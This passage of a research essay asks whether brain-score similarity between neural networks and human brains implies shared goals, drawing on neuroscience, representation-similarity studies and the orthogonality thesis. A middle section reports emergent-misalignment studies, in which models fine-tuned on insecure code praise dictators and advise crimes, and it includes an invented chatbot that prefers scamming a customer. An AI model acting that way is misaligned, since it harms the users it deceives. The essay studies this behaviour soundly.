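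The directions found in one group of people also worked for a person left out of the group. This rules out a quirk of individual brains but not a confound in the stimulus, because everyone in a dataset heard the same recording at the same pace. The directions worked only partly on a new dataset, which is a harder test. They did better than the directions of greatest variation but worse than directions fitted to the new dataset. The loss was partly related to how much the stimuli differed (a correlation of 0.58).

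A one-way brain score does not count model features that don't help predict brain activity. Here, those could be 97–99% of a model's dimensions, though more of them might help with better recordings.

Changing what a network learns from is a more direct test for shared features. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares how well networks trained on simple English stories and networks trained on computer code predict fMRI responses to 243 sentences. The two kinds did about equally well in the first block of layers, but the story-trained networks did better in every later block, by up to 0.079 in correlation. Code also has grammar and long-range structure, so some of the score must come from features specific to natural language. The number of dimensions alone does not easily explain this result.

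A single, averaged brain score can also hide differences in what each network feature predicts. *Back to the Feature* analyzes recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain as people listened to a story. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's mixed activity into more separate features. Different features predicted activity in the temporal and frontal language areas, and before and after the start of a word.

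A vision network can get a high similarity score after learning surprisingly little. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 categories. To make coarser categories, they found the directions in which an existing network's activity varied most across the photographs, then split the collection in half along each one. Three splits give 2³ = 8 categories, so each label carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits with 1,000 categories.

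Networks trained on only eight categories matched or beat those trained on 1,000 in RSA comparisons with higher visual cortex, in eight people and two macaques. When people judged which of three objects was the odd one out, the coarsely trained networks also agreed with them better than any other model tested, including some trained on far more data. But when Mehta and Bonner based the categories on raw pixels, which reflect properties like brightness and contrast, the networks matched the brain less well than an untrained network did.

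The coarse labels came from networks that had already learned a great deal, so they may contain some of what those networks learned. But hand-made categories and broad categories from a dictionary-like hierarchy produced similar results. A high score in visual cortex therefore seems to require sorting the world into roughly the right kinds of things. The networks scored well even though three bits per picture left little room for learning what people want from those things.

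### Making a model less brain-like

All the studies so far take a network as it is and measure it. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, changed the brain score on purpose to see what else would change. They took three small language models (versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama) and attached an extra readout that tried to predict fMRI recordings from the model's activity. The recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of Harry Potter and six people reading stories from a radio show. Training improved the readout but pushed the rest of the network in the opposite direction, so that the readout found less and less to use. The total loss combined two terms:

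L = 0.1 × L(language) + 10 × L(brain)

The language term kept the model good at predicting words. As a control, Merlin and Toneva put other copies through the same procedure with the fMRI images shuffled, so there was no real connection between text and brain to remove. They compared the two kinds of model only where the brain score had fallen significantly and word prediction had not.

The less brain-like models did worse on more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, word structure, discourse and reasoning. The differences were significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, the difference just missed significance on the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the radio stories, where the procedure had removed less. Models trained to be more brain-like did better than the others.

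This is some of the best evidence that brain scores reflect more than timing and word position, because removing those should only slightly lower scores on a test of meaning. But each test trains a simple classifier to read linguistic information from the model's activity, and the procedure removes whatever predicts activity in the brain's language areas. Much of what it removes is presumably linguistic information, so we should expect scores on these tests to fall. Merlin and Toneva mention other researchers' suggestion that brain-aligned models may be safer and more trustworthy. Their experiment doesn't test this, since none of the 200 tests measures what a model would choose.

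### From prediction to mechanism

Suppose that controls have dealt with every confound and a network still predicts the brain well. It is tempting to conclude that the network does what the brain does. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On logical inference over brains, behaviour, and artificial neural networks*, argue that this gets the logic backwards. Researchers can reasonably accept the following argument:

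1. If a model does what the brain does, it will predict the brain.
2. This model does what the brain does.
3. So it will predict the brain.

Guest and Martin say that, in practice, researchers observe the prediction and infer the shared mechanism. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street may have been washed by a street cleaner. The error matters here because most cognitive scientists accept multiple realizability, the idea that different mechanisms can carry out the same function. Bowers and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. A network may recognise objects by texture, whereas people rely mostly on shape. Texture and shape are correlated in natural photographs, so the network's texture features could still predict the brain's responses to shape.

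The fallacy concerns proof, and a high score can still be evidence. How strong the evidence is depends on how often high scores occur without a shared mechanism:

odds after the score = odds before × P(high score | shared mechanism) / P(high score | no shared mechanism)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of networks with a shared mechanism score highly, but so do 60% of networks without one. A high score then raises the odds of a shared mechanism only from even to 3 to 2. Control analyses matter because they reduce the share of networks that score highly without a shared mechanism. If better controls cut that share from 60% to 10%, a high score raises the odds from even to 9 to 1.

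Guest and Martin's remedy is to state, before looking at the correlation, which mechanism the brain and the model are supposed to share. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, go some way towards this by naming two principles that they think language models and brains have in common. Both encode all the structures of language as patterns across a large population of units, and both learn from the statistics of language in context instead of applying rules. They therefore consider language models plausible models of how the brain processes language, and suspect that the convergence is not a coincidence.

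Nastase and colleagues argue mainly against linguists and philosophers in the tradition of Noam Chomsky, who hold that language depends on symbols and rules. In a classic argument, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn point out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This suggests that the mind has something like a formula, "X loves Y", with slots that any name can fill. Nastase and colleagues reply that it matters what fills the slots, since "Tyler loves pancakes" makes sense and "Pancakes love Tyler" does not. Their subtler example is "drive", which goes with "crazy" or "bananas" but not with "sad", although "make" goes with all sorts of adjectives. A language model learns both patterns the same way, from examples.

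That reply shows that a system can handle the exceptions without explicit rules, but it is weaker evidence that the brain works without them. Guest and Martin worry that such lists of shared properties may be too generic. A network trained on protein sequences also has a large population of units and learns statistically from context. Nastase and colleagues attribute the shared code to learning from the statistics of language, and describe instruction tuning and feedback from people as later steps that align the models with human communicative goals. So even strong defenders of the comparison do not expect the shared code to supply those goals.

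Neuroscientists remain divided over whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work, according to *AI in neuroscience*, the news site The Transmitter's November 2026 coverage. Serre and Pavlick (2025) raised much the same question in *From Prediction to Understanding*. Mariya Toneva, who co-wrote the study of less brain-like models, takes a middle position in The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. She compares a language model to a mouse or a fruit fly, a complex system that nobody built to test a theory about the brain. Researchers first have to find out what the model computes and then how that relates to the brain, and a brain score is rarely enough to show either.

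### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If some of the similarity is real, one possible explanation is that all capable networks learn about the same world, whatever their design or training data. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed this as the Platonic representation hypothesis. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog is running" both come from the same world. On this view, a network that gets good enough at either kind of data will recover some of the world's structure.

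López-Cardona and colleagues extended the original proposal from artificial networks to brains by treating brain activity as a third product of the same reality, alongside images and text. If the hypothesis holds and brains share the ideal representation, larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that combine images with text should all match the brain better. In their review, they found support for this prediction. But this is the kind of argument Guest and Martin warn about, since these models could score better for other reasons, including the greater number of dimensions that often comes with size.

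*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size is also a problem when comparing artificial networks, because making them deeper or wider can raise their similarity scores even if they have nothing more in common. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues scrambled which stimulus went with which response and recalculated the score, a method called permutation. They used the scrambled scores to estimate how much similarity to expect by chance, and counted only the similarity above that level.

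After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of stimuli disappeared, but agreement about close neighbours remained. For example, two networks may both place "wolf" among the concepts nearest to "dog" but differ in how near it is or how far both are from "teapot". Gröger and colleagues named this more modest claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute how much the correction proves. They argue that the way it is applied can make the overall convergence disappear. Researchers often compare many layers and keep the highest score, and correcting that maximum can remove the trend with size. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

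Similarity between networks also doesn't guarantee similarity to brains. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, separately trained copies of networks trained on binary data were almost as similar to one another as the copies trained on stories were. But their activity used only about three effective dimensions, compared with about 26 for the story-trained networks.

Part of the dispute arises because the word "same" is vague. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify which differences between two representations they will ignore. The flexibility of the map between representations matters as much when comparing two networks as when comparing a network with a brain. Two systems can also agree on one set of stimuli and differ on another, so a match on photographs of animals and food may not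 hold for a threat or a bribe.

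## Why one representation can serve opposite goals

Even if a network's representations matched a brain's perfectly, for threats and bribes as well as for photographs of food, the two could still have opposite goals, because a representation does not determine how a system uses it.

### Same features, opposite weights

Let φ(s) be the list of features that a system computes for a situation s, and let w be a list of weights, one per feature. The system scores the situation by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results:

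V(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

It then picks the available option with the highest score. Here φ is the representation and w is the readout.

Take a chatbot that a customer has asked about a pension. It computes two features of each possible outcome, how much the customer benefits and how badly the customer is deceived. The numbers are invented:

| Outcome | φ (benefit, deception) | Score if w = (1, −1) | Score if w = (−1, 1) |
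|---|---|---|---|
| honest advice | (4, 0) | 4 | −4 |
| no reply | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a scam | (0, 3) | −3 | 3 |

The distance between honest advice and no reply is 4, between no reply and the scam is 3, and between honest advice and the scam is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Both chatbots have this dissimilarity matrix, so RSA gives the pair a perfect score of 1, and an encoding model would predict the same brain activity from either. But the first chatbot prefers honest advice, then no reply, then the scam, and the second has the reverse order.

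Negating w reverses the preferences for any number of situations and features, because (−w) · φ(s) is always −(w · φ(s)). Other weights can change the preferences only partly. With the same matrix and w = (1, 1), the chatbot puts honest advice first but prefers the scam to no reply. With w = (1, 0), it is indifferent between the scam and no reply.

### When the preference is part of the representation

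One could object that real systems do not keep w hidden away in a separate box. The score has to exist somewhere as activity, and a researcher who records widely enough will record it along with everything else. So let the system have 100 dimensions of activity, all equally variable, and let the first track how much the system favours an outcome. The squared distance between two patterns a and b is

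d² = (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₀₀ − b₁₀₀)²

Flipping the sign of the first dimension leaves every distance unchanged, because (−a₁ + b₁)² equals (a₁ − b₁)². The same was true of the unit that responded to pleasant pictures. Deleting the dimension removes one of 100 terms that are equal on average, which lowers the squared distances by about 1%. If the dimensions vary independently, the squared distances before and after the deletion correlate at about 0.995. Brain recordings are far too noisy to reveal a difference that small.

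A correlation-based dissimilarity would change slightly after the flip, because correlation subtracts each pattern's average. If the preference accounted for half of all the variation, deleting it would be obvious, but reversing it would still leave the straight-line distances unchanged.

Something like this reversal occurs in language models. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activity that tracks which tasks the model prefers. For the default assistant, activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but when the model played an evil character, it was high for phishing.

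### What similarity scores compare

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed how several standard similarity scores relate to readouts. They chose a target, such as the customer's benefit in each outcome, found the weights that best extract it from each of two systems, and compared the two outputs. Averaged over many uncorrelated targets, the agreement between the outputs equals familiar measures, including centred kernel alignment, a close relative of RSA.

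A high score therefore means that an outsider who wanted the same information from both systems could usually extract it in much the same form. The calculation uses the best weights for each target and ignores the weights the systems themselves use. A target and its opposite also contribute equally to the score, so measuring how good something is counts the same as measuring how bad it is.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved a broader separation between representation and function in two-layer linear networks. In these networks the output is

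y = W₂W₁x

where W₁ turns the input x into hidden activity and W₂ is the readout. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity and leaves the output alone. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's representations of items in a hierarchy into the shape of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy. They then did something similar, with two elephants, in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits.

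The separation also works in the other direction, since W₂ can change by itself. Braun and colleagues used regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. On average, the predictions were only slightly better for pairs that computed the same function than for pairs that computed different ones. Prediction accuracy depended more on whether each network's hidden layer also carried information that its task did not need.

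### Relevance and direction

Still, nobody finds elephants in networks that have been trained normally, which is the best argument for the other side. Goals do affect which features a system learns. Braun and colleagues found that neither accuracy on new data nor resistance to noisy input forces the hidden layer to reflect the task, but resistance to noise in the weights does. A network that has to keep working while its weights fluctuate does best with small hidden activity and small readout weights, and in that case the training data fully determine its similarity matrix. Synapses fluctuate, and many training methods keep weights small, so they suggest that this pressure may help explain why brains and networks resemble each other.

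Their formula predicts how a network trained to output only the score, and to be robust to noise in its weights, will represent the pension chatbot's three outcomes. If the scores are 4 for advice, 0 for no reply and −3 for the scam, the network will place the outcomes along a line, with distances in the proportions 4 (advice to no reply), 3 (no reply to scam) and 7 (advice to scam). If the chatbot cares only about benefit, the scores are 4, 0 and 0, and the scam lands on the same point as no reply because the network doesn't need to distinguish them to output the score. So a researcher who saw only the hidden layer could tell whether deception matters to this chatbot.

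But the researcher could not tell *how* it matters. In this simple case, the similarity of two outcomes is proportional to the product of their scores, and reversing the sign of both scores doesn't change their product. The chatbot that likes scams has the same values of 4, 3 and 7.

A representation can be evidence that something matters to a system's goals without being evidence of whether the system seeks or avoids it. A doctor and a poisoner both need to know the lethal dose, and either would be more likely to remember it than someone with no interest in it. Game-playing agents also learn to represent things that affect their score, whether prizes or hazards.

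According to *Representation biases* (2025), networks trained on several tasks can look very similar to networks trained only on the easy task, because simple features dominate the activity of both. The networks do share some computations, but a feature that is harder to compute may matter a great deal to behaviour and barely affect the measured similarity.

### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misbehaviour

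The chatbot is invented, but a little extra training has turned a real helpful model into a broadly harmful one. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for dictators and advice to commit crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

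*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, so most answers remained acceptable. When Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The rate also varies a lot between models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open-weight coding model.

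In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after this kind of training. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those whose activity had risen most. One of these, named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens the ones that make bad code or bad advice more likely.

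The changes to the weights can be very simple. A rank-1 adapter leaves the original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two lists of numbers, a and b:

W′ = W + baᵀ

For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank-1 adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with their own in *An Emergent Mirage*. The adapter is small only in its number of adjustable values, because the set-up multiplies its effect by a large scaling factor.

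Nadaf tested whether the relevant directions exist before the harmful training. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in the model's activity gave a small set of directions. Adding them to the original model, without harmful training, raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning on harmful data cut the rate from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behavior in the data, so part of the reduction may come simply from the model learning less. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports reductions of up to 95% from constraining a fixed set of features.

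It is less certain that further training can reverse misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%. Rao and colleagues at first saw an equally quick recovery in a different model trained on financial advice, but the recovery largely disappeared when they made the safe answers as short as the risky ones. They did not repeat the GPT-4o experiment, so its result may still hold, but it needs the same check.

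The evidence does not support the idea that fine-tuning leaves φ alone and only flips w. Drake and Eberstadt found that training all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code had almost no broad effect (0.3% misaligned answers, compared with 3.4% when they trained an adapter). When they trained the model on bad medical advice and steered it away from the misaligned direction during training, the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that the harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart, which would be a change in the representation itself. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, found that behaviour and alignment-related representations tend to shift together after various kinds of further training.

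The experiments do support the weaker claim that a simple change to a model's weights can alter what it recommends across many subjects while preserving its fluency and most of its knowledge. A measure dominated by fluency and knowledge could easily miss this change.

### Brain scores before and after fine-tuning

The obvious test is to measure a model's brain score before and after it becomes misaligned. Nobody appears to have published one.

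Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest study, *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*. They used fine-tuning or prompts to turn three language models into specialists in six kinds of content, including social, spatial and numerical. In fMRI data from 49 people, fine-tuning one of the models changed its accuracy at predicting activity across the whole brain by only 1.0%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Yet the specialists tended to predict best in the brain regions that matched their specialties. Training on pirate English and other odd styles changed a model's activity nearly four times as much as specialist training did, but didn't produce that pattern.

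An overall brain score can therefore stay the same while the content of a model's activity changes, and a comparison by region may detect the change. But these specialists differed in what they focused on, and nobody gave them different goals. A social specialist with the goal of helping people and one with the goal of harming them might both match the brain's social regions.

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) came closer to the subject of values in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, a project that Cirstea supervised. They fine-tuned small models on moral judgements and compared the models' activity with fMRI recordings of people judging harmful and impure acts. After this training, RoBERTa-large averaged 79% on new moral questions, but its brain score fell from 0.173 to 0.145, a small change next to a standard deviation of about 0.1. No model's brain score improved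 significantly. This looks like a change in function that was not reflected in the brain score, but the score may have been too poor a measure to reflect any change, since the models did no better in regions linked to moral reasoning than in the visual regions used as a control.

*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) reports that GPT-2 XL predicted MEG recordings of brain activity better after fine-tuning on social or physical knowledge, although the improvement may have come from the model getting better at language in general.

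A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same insecure code, one with the security-course framing and one without, and compare both with the same brain recordings, region by region. It would work only if the two models behaved differently. In Nadaf's own runs they did not. With the educational framing, 4.5–8.0% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.8–5.2% without it. If two models that behaved clearly differently had equal brain scores, the result would show in trained models what the chatbot example shows only in theory. A lower score for the harmful model would be harder to interpret, because a loss of coherence would also lower the score.

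### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, which Ilio criticizes on LessWrong, is a general claim about minds. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defined intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and proposed that more or less any level of it could go with more or less any final goal. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and physically.

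The formal result fits the thesis, because any weights w can be combined with any features φ, however rich. A richer φ allows more goals. For example, a chatbot with no feature for deception can't seek or avoid deception, but adding that feature makes both possible.

Bostrom argues that a being could fully understand suffering and still be indifferent to it, which many people doubt. He first cites David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a very intelligent system might never acquire them. Bostrom also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning.

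The calculation with φ and w cannot settle this dispute, because it assumes that the weights can vary freely, which the objector denies. If truly grasping suffering fixes the sign of its weight, then no system could share our φ and have the opposite w. The misaligned language models pose a problem for this view, since they can describe harm fluently while recommending it, but the objector can reply that the models do not truly grasp harm. Brain scores do not help either side, because they would be the same whichever sign the weight had.

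Bostrom does suggest that a digital copy of a person's whole brain might inherit that person's goals, although he warns that the copying could corrupt them. Such a copy would include the readout as well as the features, whereas a language model that predicts activity in language cortex shares at most some of the features.

A more modest objection is that understanding makes some goals *more likely* even if it rules none out. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't contradict this objection, and emergent misalignment gives the objection some support. Training on one bad habit changed models' answers on many subjects at once, so in these models the weights on different features do not vary independently. They seem to change together in groups, which Wang and colleagues trace to characters in the training text. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What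 Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards.

A network with such bundles is perhaps unlikely to end up with a final goal like counting grains of sand, one of Bostrom's examples. But the toxic persona is also a bundle, and when Wang and colleagues strengthened it, GPT-4o answered like a comic-book villain. Human writing contains villains as well as helpful assistants, so learning from it may make a model's goals more recognisable without making them kinder.

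## Whether a shared prediction objective implies shared goals

Language models learn from human writing by predicting it, and the human brain may learn language partly in the same way. If it does, brains and language models share a training objective. In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases, rather than a goal in the everyday sense. The trained network may or may not have the goal of changing that quantity in the same direction.

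### What the next-word loss rewards

For a text of N words, the next-word loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, given the words before it. (Most models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, give an example from a podcast in which a man throws down cookies to tempt some monkeys. Just before the word "monkeys", GPT-2 gave it a probability of 0.82, for a loss of −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20. A probability of 0.01 would have meant a loss of 4.61. Training shifts the weights to lower the average.

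If q is the true distribution of next words, the expected loss has two parts:

expected loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The entropy H(q) measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The divergence KL(q ‖ p) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each word the probability with which people would write it. After "The swindler assured the widow that her savings were", the model should give "safe" a high probability, although the claim is false. The loss scores predictions by the same rule whatever the purpose of the text, whether it is a ransom note or a sermon.

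The loss also does not reward a model for steering text toward words that are easier to predict. During next-word training, the text is already written, so a model's guess cannot change the words that follow. A system that chose its own text and had low loss as its goal could write the same word forever, but next-word training does not push a model toward this.

### Evidence that the brain predicts words too

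Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the brain's language system and successful language models are both optimised to predict upcoming words, as an efficient way of extracting meaning. Part of the evidence comes from comparing models. Those that predicted the next word better had higher brain scores, and they also better fitted how long 180 people took to read each word of some stories (a correlation of 0.67 between prediction and fit).

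When Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues used stricter test data, the correlation between word-prediction accuracy and brain scores largely disappeared in the recordings they tested, but other recordings also show it. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* reports a better-controlled comparison of 32 network designs, each tested at 100 stages of training. Accuracy at predicting words correlated with brain scores at 0.77 in MEG and 0.57 in fMRI.

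Goldstein and colleagues looked for signs of prediction in brain activity. They first asked 50 people to guess each of the podcast's 5,113 words. On average, 28% guessed a given word correctly, and the words people guessed correctly most often tended to be those to which GPT-2 gave a high probability (a correlation of 0.79). Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on or in the brain then listened to the same podcast without being asked to guess anything.

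A word's identity helped predict the patients' brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before they heard the word. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, activity before the patients heard the next word fitted GPT-2's prediction, and activity afterwards fitted the word they heard. Activity before a word was higher when GPT-2 was more confident in its prediction. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was higher for words with higher surprisal (−ln p, where p is the probability GPT-2 gave the word), which is the same quantity that next-word training reduces.

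Brain signals recorded after a word are stronger evidence of prediction than signals recorded before it. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, repeated the pre-onset analysis on the sound of the speech and on fixed lists of numbers that represent each word regardless of context, neither of which can predict anything. A word's identity helped to "predict" the sound that came before it, and did so better when the word was easy to guess. The regression could do this because neighbouring words tend to go together. Neither removing repeated word pairs nor subtracting what the previous word could explain eliminated the effect. The finding about wrong guesses may have the same explanation, since GPT-2 bases its guesses on the preceding words and even the wrong ones will tend to go with those words.

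Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, tested whether brain activity before a word resembles activity after it. If listeners retrieve a word before hearing it, the brain's usual pattern for that word should appear early. They fitted a regression to activity about 300 milliseconds after the start of each word and applied it to earlier moments. The regression worked no earlier than 400 milliseconds before the word. This overlap disappeared when they removed the correlation between earlier and later brain activity, although the word still helped to predict the earlier activity. They found clearer signs that activity related to previous words persists.

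This evidence doesn't rule out prediction in the brain, and Schönmann and colleagues say explicitly that they are not questioning prediction itself. People's reading times and brain responses vary with how predictable a word is. According to Neuroscience News' *Human Brains and AI Share Predictive Language Processing Principles*, Kölbl and colleagues (2026) found that in 29 people listening to an audiobook, the N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word, was smaller for nouns to which language models assigned a high probability. There was also more brain activity before those nouns. But a smaller N400 could also mean that a likely word is easier to fit into the sentence once it has been heard. The brain's sensitivity to predictability is therefore well established, but it is much less certain that the brain calls up particular words in advance.

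### An alternative explanation

Even a perfect correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores would not show why the two are correlated. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, propose that predicting words is one of many ways to discover features of language that are useful for almost everything, including predicting brain activity. They dispute the use of brain scores as support for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from the errors.

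"Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?" took 97 representations from language models, translation systems and programs that label parts of speech, and used each to predict fMRI recordings of five people listening to podcasts. How well a representation predicted the next word correlated at 0.847 with how well it predicted the recordings. How useful it was for reconstructing the other 96 representations correlated with the same measure at 0.864, which is not significantly different. As a deliberately implausible comparison, the paper also measured how well each representation could reconstruct the features of a system that translates English into German. This correlated with predicting the recordings at 0.780, although none of the five listeners spoke fluent German. It is implausible that the brain understands English by translating it into German, and the simplest explanation is that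 rich representations do well on all three measures.

Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of a single model. The last of the 12 layers in the smallest GPT-2 is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth was better at predicting brain activity. Adding the last layer to the ninth did not improve the prediction anywhere in the cortex. If the brain represented its next-word predictions much as GPT-2 does, the last layer should have improved the prediction somewhere. The brain could still be making predictions too fast for fMRI to detect, or predicting ideas instead of words. Antonello and Huth do not offer their results as evidence against predictive coding.

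Other studies have separated prediction from brain scores more directly. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) controlled for next-word performance and for information about individual words, and some similarity to the brain remained. In the later experiment by Merlin and Toneva, training made models less brain-like while their word prediction stayed about the same. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues found in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) that a model's loss on new text was a poor guide to its brain score. In their review, López-Cardona and colleagues describe work by Hosseini and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, were already close to the best brain scores, and further gains in word prediction did not improve those scores.

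*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) shows in the most detail where the link between prediction and brain scores fails. It followed eight models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through 34 stages of training on the same text. Brain scores rose as the models learned grammar and levelled off early, while world knowledge and social reasoning kept improving. The correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores faded once the models became better at language than people. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes a similar pattern for reading times, which the surprise values of larger models fit worse. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion parameters matched the brain as well as models with 7 to 14 billion.

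*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted activity in similar brain areas in all three languages. But changes in surprise from layer to layer did not match changes in how well each layer predicted brain activity, and contextual features did not consistently predict it better than fixed word features. Yang and colleagues think the match between models and brains reflects stable information about words and meanings that persists across layers, and they see little evidence in it for a shared computation.

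These results weaken the first step of the argument from a shared objective. Training a network to predict words makes it more brain-like up to a point, after which lowering the loss further doesn't increase the similarity. Training it on other demanding language tasks might also make it more brain-like.

### From the loss to what a system pursues

Even if the brain does learn language by minimising exactly the same loss as a neural network, we would still have to establish separately what computation each system had learned and what each system pursued.

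Models trained with the same loss can compute different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues studied eight models that shared a loss and a training text, yet the three smallest did no better than chance on many tests of knowledge and reasoning. Computations can also be similar when the losses differ. For example, a translation system's features resemble those of a next-word predictor closely enough that one set can be partly reconstructed from the other.

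A system's goals depend on how it uses what it has computed. A model trained only to predict the next word is much like the detective who lists what a shopper buys, since it only learns to match what other people have done. It will continue a blackmailer's letter with threats and a nurse's with advice, even though its training objective was the same throughout. If motivation is what a system is disposed to bring about across situations, such a model may have too little of it to compare with a person's. Even identical features allow opposite preferences, as the example of the two chatbots with opposite weights showed.

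### Prediction alongside reward and bodily regulation

Someone who is hungry and correctly predicts that there will be no dinner has made no prediction error, but is still hungry. Prediction in the cortex has to work together with something that registers hunger and makes food worth getting.

Steven Byrnes's division of the brain gives that job to the steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which monitors things like pain, temperature and blood sugar. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum, and makes up about 96% of the brain by volume. A child's learning subsystem may discover that the smell of a bakery comes just before a bun. The steering subsystem is the reason that the bun matters. (How dopamine carries reward signals is a subject of its own.)

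A language model trained only on prediction has no counterpart to the steering subsystem. It could still learn a lot about hunger from text, including when hungry people steal and what they say when caught, but nothing in its training makes food worth getting.

Critics can object that the brain does not divide neatly into steering and learning parts. In *Interoceptive predictions in the brain* (2015), Lisa Feldman Barrett and W. Kyle Simmons argued that some areas of the cortex help regulate the heart, hormones and energy use by predicting what the body is about to need. If so, the cortex does some steering as well as learning, and the boundary between the two is not where the anatomy suggests. Byrnes could reply that these areas learn to regulate the body under the control of innate signals from below the cortex. That would preserve the distinction between the two functions but concede that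 they do not correspond neatly to separate brain regions.

People who broadly accept the division still disagree about how much of an adult's values come from innate reward and how much from language and culture. A larger role for culture would make it more plausible that people and language models come to share goals, because the models learn from much of the same culture. However, the models learn it by predicting text, while a child also learns it through praise, punishment and company.

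### Theories on which desire is a prediction

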